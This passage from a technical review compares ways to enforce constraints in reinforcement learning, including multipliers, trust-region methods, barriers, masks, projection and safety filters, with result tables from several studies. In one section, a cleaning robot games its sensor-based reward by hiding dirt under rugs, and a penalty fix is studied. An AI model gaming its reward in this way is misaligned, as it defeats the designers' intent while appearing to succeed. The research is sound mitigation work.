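The case for multipliers is strongest when a task has several requirements, each with a tolerated rate of violation. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how hard it is to find fixed weights for such a task. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven weights per requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent with every combination for 3 million steps.

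| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did the task well |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both and did the task well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did the task well |

The difficulty depends on which requirements are imposed, as well as how many. Looking at the marker hardly interferes with reaching the goal, whereas lava is often in the way. Each combination also seems to have been run only once, so some of the failures may be due to an unlucky seed. The requirements also allow some violations, and a fixed weight works worst in that case, even with a single constraint. The experiment supports Ramirez and colleagues' case against fixed penalties, but it doesn't show that penalties for three zero-violation constraints would be as hard to tune.

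Roy and colleagues propose giving each requirement its own multiplier and a yes-or-no cost, so that the designer specifies a rate instead of a weight. If the agent takes a long time to discover a required behaviour, that behaviour's multiplier can grow very large and destabilise training. Roy and colleagues therefore rescale the multipliers so that they and the main reward's weight always add up to 1. The main reward may then get almost no weight while the agent is looking for a feasible policy, so they also make success at the main task a constraint. With GRPO, the designer should also normalise the reward and each cost separately, as in Constrained GRPO.

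### Trust regions

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from 2017, has no penalty weight to choose. Each update searches the trust region, the set of policies close to the current one, for the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the limit. Achiam describes CPO as the first constrained deep-learning algorithm to guarantee that every update nearly satisfies the constraint.

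That guarantee didn't hold up well on harder tasks. In 2019, Achiam and others at OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid. On these tasks, simple multiplier versions of standard algorithms met the cost limits more reliably than CPO, whose updates rely on approximations. This result led Achiam back to multipliers and then to PID control.

*CSPO* (2026) tested 12 methods on nine tasks with a limit of 25 on average cost, and its results show a similar pattern on the navigation tasks. The table gives return and cost for four methods on those tasks, as interquartile means over five seeds.

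| Task | CPO | PPO with multiplier | PPO with PID multiplier | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, pressing buttons | 0.9, 33.3 | 0.5, 25.8 | −1.4, 32.7 | 0.7, 23.4 |
| Car, reaching goals | 26.7, 27.4 | 27.7, 26.8 | 6.2, 24.6 | 27.1, 24.0 |
| Point robot, pressing buttons | 7.0, 25.0 | 9.1, 24.1 | 1.4, 24.0 | 10.2, 24.4 |
| Point robot, reaching goals | 22.6, 26.9 | 21.8, 22.0 | 6.4, 25.1 | 23.8, 23.7 |

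The plain multiplier had a lower cost than CPO on all four tasks. PID control lost most of the return here, though it did much better than the plain multiplier on two walking and running tasks. A designer should therefore test PID control on the actual task before assuming it is an improvement. The average costs are close to the limit of 25, so many individual episodes must have exceeded it.

### Correcting the lag

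The method introduced in *CSPO* keeps the multiplier but adds a temporary penalty while the policy is over the limit. If g is the excess cost, the effective multiplier is

λ + α · g / ‖∇g‖²

where α is between 0 and 1 and ∇g is the gradient of the cost. The added term comes from the shortest step that would bring the policy back to the limit. If a small change to the policy reduces the cost a great deal, the correction is gentle. If the cost barely responds, the correction is stronger.

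With a 1% limit in the ten-step example and α = 0.3, the added term is about 2.4 at the start, so from the first update, the policy becomes less likely to choose "right" at step 3. When p₃ = 0.02, the term is about 7.8, which partly makes up for the shrinking softmax gradient. In practice, the algorithm caps and smooths this term.

*CSPO* argues that fixed penalties need careful tuning to avoid either persistent violations or excessive caution. But its own α also had to be chosen, at 0.85 for the walking and running tasks and 0.3 for navigation, although an adaptive version exists. The paper also warns that the correction may work less well when sparse or discontinuous costs make the cost gradients noisy. This warning applies to rare yes-or-no violations, whose costs are both sparse and discontinuous.

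### Barriers and exact penalties

Other recent methods change the shape of the penalty. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, object that a multiplier reacts only after a violation. Their method, PCPO, uses a barrier, a penalty that starts below the limit and steepens as the cost approaches it. If the cost is s below the limit, the barrier acts like a multiplier of 1/(τs), up to a maximum of τ. With τ = 10, the multiplier is 0.1 when s is 1, 1 when s is 0.1, and 10 when s is 0.01 or less, including when the cost is over the limit.

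In tests on four simulated robots with speed limits, PCPO's average cost over six seeds was within the cost limit on all four. TRPO with a multiplier stayed within it on only one and got less reward on all four, though the confidence intervals were wide. On the HalfCheetah, for example, where the cost limit was 450, PCPO had a reward of 3,747 and a cost of 432, while TRPO had a reward of 3,303 and a cost of 515.

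Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey make a related objection in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, that penalties which start abruptly at the limit destabilise training. Their method, IP3O, gives the agent a small bonus for staying below the limit. The bonus levels off, so going far below the limit adds little, and it changes smoothly into a linear penalty above the limit. A setting, α, controls the size of the bonus. On two running tasks with a cost limit of 25, α = 0.5 kept the cost within the limit, while α = 0.1 earned more reward but led to frequent violations. They used a different α for each of their three groups of tasks.

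*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FCPO, which combines a trust region with a linear penalty on the excess. When every policy in the trust region breaks the constraint, CPO has no valid update, but FCPO can still choose the policy with the best penalised score. They prove that, with a large enough penalty weight, an idealised version of FCPO never increases the total violation from one update to the next, though the practical algorithm uses approximations.

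FCPO and IP3O still require a penalty weight at least as large as the optimal Lagrange multiplier, which the designer doesn't know in advance. PCPO replaces the weight with τ, which the designer also has to tune.

These methods also help less with a hard constraint than with a budget. If a violating episode has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0, the excess equals the violation probability, which is never negative. PCPO's barrier then always stays on its linear section, where it equals τ times that probability plus a constant. IP3O's bonus never applies, and FCPO's penalty is also a fixed weight times the violation probability. Apart from PCPO's constant, all three penalties become M · Pr(V = 1), the average of the fixed penalty. Other parts of the algorithms, such as limits on the size of each update and separate critics for cost, can still make training steadier.

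### Masks

A mask sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and rescales the others. In the ten-step example, masking "right" at step 3 satisfies the hard constraint exactly, which a penalty can't do while the agent samples from a softmax policy. It also removes the need to choose M or work out which step caused a violation. With a mean baseline, it takes 8 episodes for the standard error of the gradient estimate at each of the other steps to match the true gradient, compared with 9,809 for a penalty of 100.

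The mask also stops the policy from learning anything at step 3. Only one action remains, so its probability is always 1 and the gradient of its log-probability is zero. This is harmless while the mask stays in place. If someone removes it after training, the logit for step 3 is still at its starting value, and the policy breaks the constraint in half of its episodes. In a network with shared weights, p₃ might have risen, because "right" earns reward at every other step.

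*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) shows how much learning signal masks can remove. Liu trained REINFORCE agents to balance a pole on a cart, and masked actions using rules extracted from each agent's own earlier behaviour. Wherever a rule applied, it left only one action available, so that step contributed nothing to the gradient. This happened on between 36.7% and 74.4% of training steps. The masks raised the return with some seeds, in one case from 154 to the maximum of 500, and sharply lowered it with others, in one case from 500 to 96.

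These masks enforced habits instead of safety rules, and Liu points to another flaw that may explain part of the damage. The program kept updating its rules from masked behaviour, so on average 68% of the evidence for the final rules came from the masks themselves. Masking only known forbidden actions avoids this loop, but designers should still check how often the mask leaves just one choice.

A mask must also block the action that makes a violation unavoidable. For the drone that climbs too fast to stop in time, that action is the throttle burst, so designing the mask requires knowing how quickly the drone can brake.

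### Projection in the heating study

When actions are continuous, a program can replace a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one, which is called projection. Chen and colleagues tested it in their building study alongside a fixed penalty and a multiplier. The policy chose the airflow and heating for each room. The program used a heat model to find the combinations that would keep the room within its temperature range at the next step, then moved the policy's choice to the nearest one. If no combination would keep the room in range, the program left the choice unchanged.

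The table gives the total loss in thousandths per step, with the part due to discomfort in brackets. The first two rows are averages over three seeds, and the last two rows are averages over two seeds.

| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Multiplier | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1,200,000 | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
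| 3,000,000 | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

Projection kept the rooms comfortable from the start. The multiplier took much longer but reached the lowest total loss. By the end, the multiplier had risen from 1 to between 50 and 61, because the policy met the comfort limit only when the simulated building was almost empty.

The fixed penalty failed even though it was large enough. Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight on comfort was about 3.9 times the smallest weight at which keeping the rooms comfortable was worth the energy. They suspect that credit assignment was the cause. All the rooms shared one reward, so what happened in the other rooms diluted the signal from one room's discomfort. Their experiment didn't test this explanation, which they could have done by, for example, giving each room its own penalty.

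With projection, the policy began to waste energy after about 1.3 million steps in both runs, although the rooms stayed comfortable. The cause is unknown, but Chen and colleagues suggest that the learning rule credits the action the policy proposed, while the building responds to the projected one. The policy gradient remains valid if we treat the projection as part of the environment. However, many proposals can lead to the same projected action, and the policy can't learn which of them is better when they all earn the same reward. Projection thus removes the need to assign penalties for violations to particular actions, but it can make learning from ordinary rewards harder.

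If a model is good enough for projection, it may be good enough to choose the actions directly. On the challenge's hidden test buildings, the controller that used the heat model with a hard constraint scored 0.012, where lower is better. PPO scored 0.035 with the multiplier, 0.050 with projection and 0.059 with the fixed penalty. Each PPO score comes from one run stopped at 1.2 million steps.

The study also used the model-based controller to test how well a penalty weight transfers to new buildings. The weight that did best on the 30 training scenarios scored 0.2% better than the hard constraint there, but 3.9% worse on 48 new buildings and 11.6% worse in Phoenix. A much larger weight matched the hard constraint on both sets. But when the researchers rescored the runs with comfort worth less than it cost to provide, a soft constraint beat the hard one by up to 28%. A penalty is the right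 choice when the designer wants a trade-off.

### Safety filters

Projection in the building study checked only the next step. A safety filter also checks that the agent can stay safe afterwards. The filter in *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) simulates 20 steps ahead to find a series of actions that ends in a region known to be safe. If no such series can start with the policy's action, the filter substitutes the closest action that can start one. If its model is accurate, the filter can therefore intervene before a violation becomes unavoidable.

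One experiment used PPO to train a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. In runs with a safety filter, episodes started only from states that the filter could certify as safe, and the agent received a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction the filter made. In the unfiltered runs, the agent received a fixed penalty for every step that broke a constraint. The maximum return was 250, and the results are averages over five seeds.

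| Training method | Training steps in violation | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 82.8% | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, fixed penalty 0.1 | 67.0% | 210 | 222 |
| No filter, fixed penalty 1 | 74.5% | 199 | 207 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 0.22% | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 0.22% | 211 | 211 |

The main gain was safety during training. Some violations remained because the designers had softened the filter's constraints so that it could always find a solution. The best filtered policy beat the best unfiltered one by only 2%, well within the spread of the results. Filtering made each training step about five times slower, although the agent needed fewer steps.

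The correction penalty assigns blame precisely because it falls on the unsafe action itself, before any violation, and grows with the size of the change needed. It also gives the policy a reason to prefer one corrected action over another, which the policy in the building study lacked. But it adds a weight to choose, and the last column shows why the choice matters. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched the filter off, the policy trained with a weight of 1 had come to depend on it, and its return collapsed. The policy trained with a weight of 10 kept its return but still broke the constraints, so the filter has to stay on after training.

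The filter's reliability also depends on how accurate its model is. In a more realistic simulator, where the model was less accurate and the team added random disturbances, a filtered agent with a correction weight of 1 still broke a constraint on 6.3% of training steps. An unfiltered agent with a fixed penalty of 1 did so on 14.3%.

### When a fixed penalty is enough

A fixed penalty is hard to improve on when the designer knows exactly how much reward the agent gains from a violation. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives an example. A robot on a 5 × 5 grid should carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, but its reward is based on a sensor's count of cells that don't look dirty. Trained on this reward alone, the robot hid dirt under rugs and delivered none.

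Osei then subtracted 2 points each time the robot covered dirt, and 2 points if it was still carrying dirt at the end. Covering dirt gains 1 sensor point, so any penalty above 1 makes it a net loss, and no adaptive multiplier was needed to find a large enough value. The penalty for covering dirt also applies on the same step as the action, which makes credit assignment easy. The retrained robot never covered dirt and delivered two of the four pieces.

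Besides changing the penalty, the study added demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. When an earlier version lost its demonstrations during training, its performance fell back towards that of the original robot. The right penalty removed the incentive to cheat, but the robot still needed help to discover the better behaviour. The study also used only one layout and a deep Q-network, which learns action values instead of following a policy gradient.

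The charge for undelivered dirt was less successful. Osei reports that the robot no longer abandoned dirt, but the final run has a total cost of 1 with no covering, so the robot must have ended it still carrying a piece. The charge comes late, and with a discount factor of 0.95, it is worth less than the 1 point gained by picking up the dirt if it arrives 14 or more steps after the pickup. Discounting therefore weakened the deterrent, but it can't fully explain the failure, because delivering the dirt would still have earned more reward.

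### Choosing a method

The following table assumes that a feasible policy exists. If violations during training would cause real harm, only the first two rows are suitable outside a simulator.

| Requirement | What is known about the environment | Recommended method |
|---|---|---|
| No violations | A rule identifies every action that leads to one | Mask those actions during training and use |
| No violations | A model predicts the effects of actions far enough ahead | Use a safety filter during training and use, with a penalty for corrections. Compare it with a controller that uses the model directly |
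| No violations | No model, but violations are visible when they happen | Apply a fixed penalty at that step or end the episode there, then test the violation rate |
| No violations | Violations are visible only at the end, but their causes are known | Add a record of the causes to the state and start with a small sufficient penalty |
| No violations | Violations are visible only at the end and their causes are unknown | Learn which steps to charge from labelled episodes, and check the result by changing single actions in a simulator |
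| A tolerated rate or average cost | Cost is measurable in every batch | Use a multiplier. Try PID control or CSPO if it oscillates |
| Several tolerated rates | Each behaviour is measurable separately | Use one multiplier per requirement and keep their total weight bounded |
| A trade-off | The price of a violation is known | Use a fixed penalty equal to that price |
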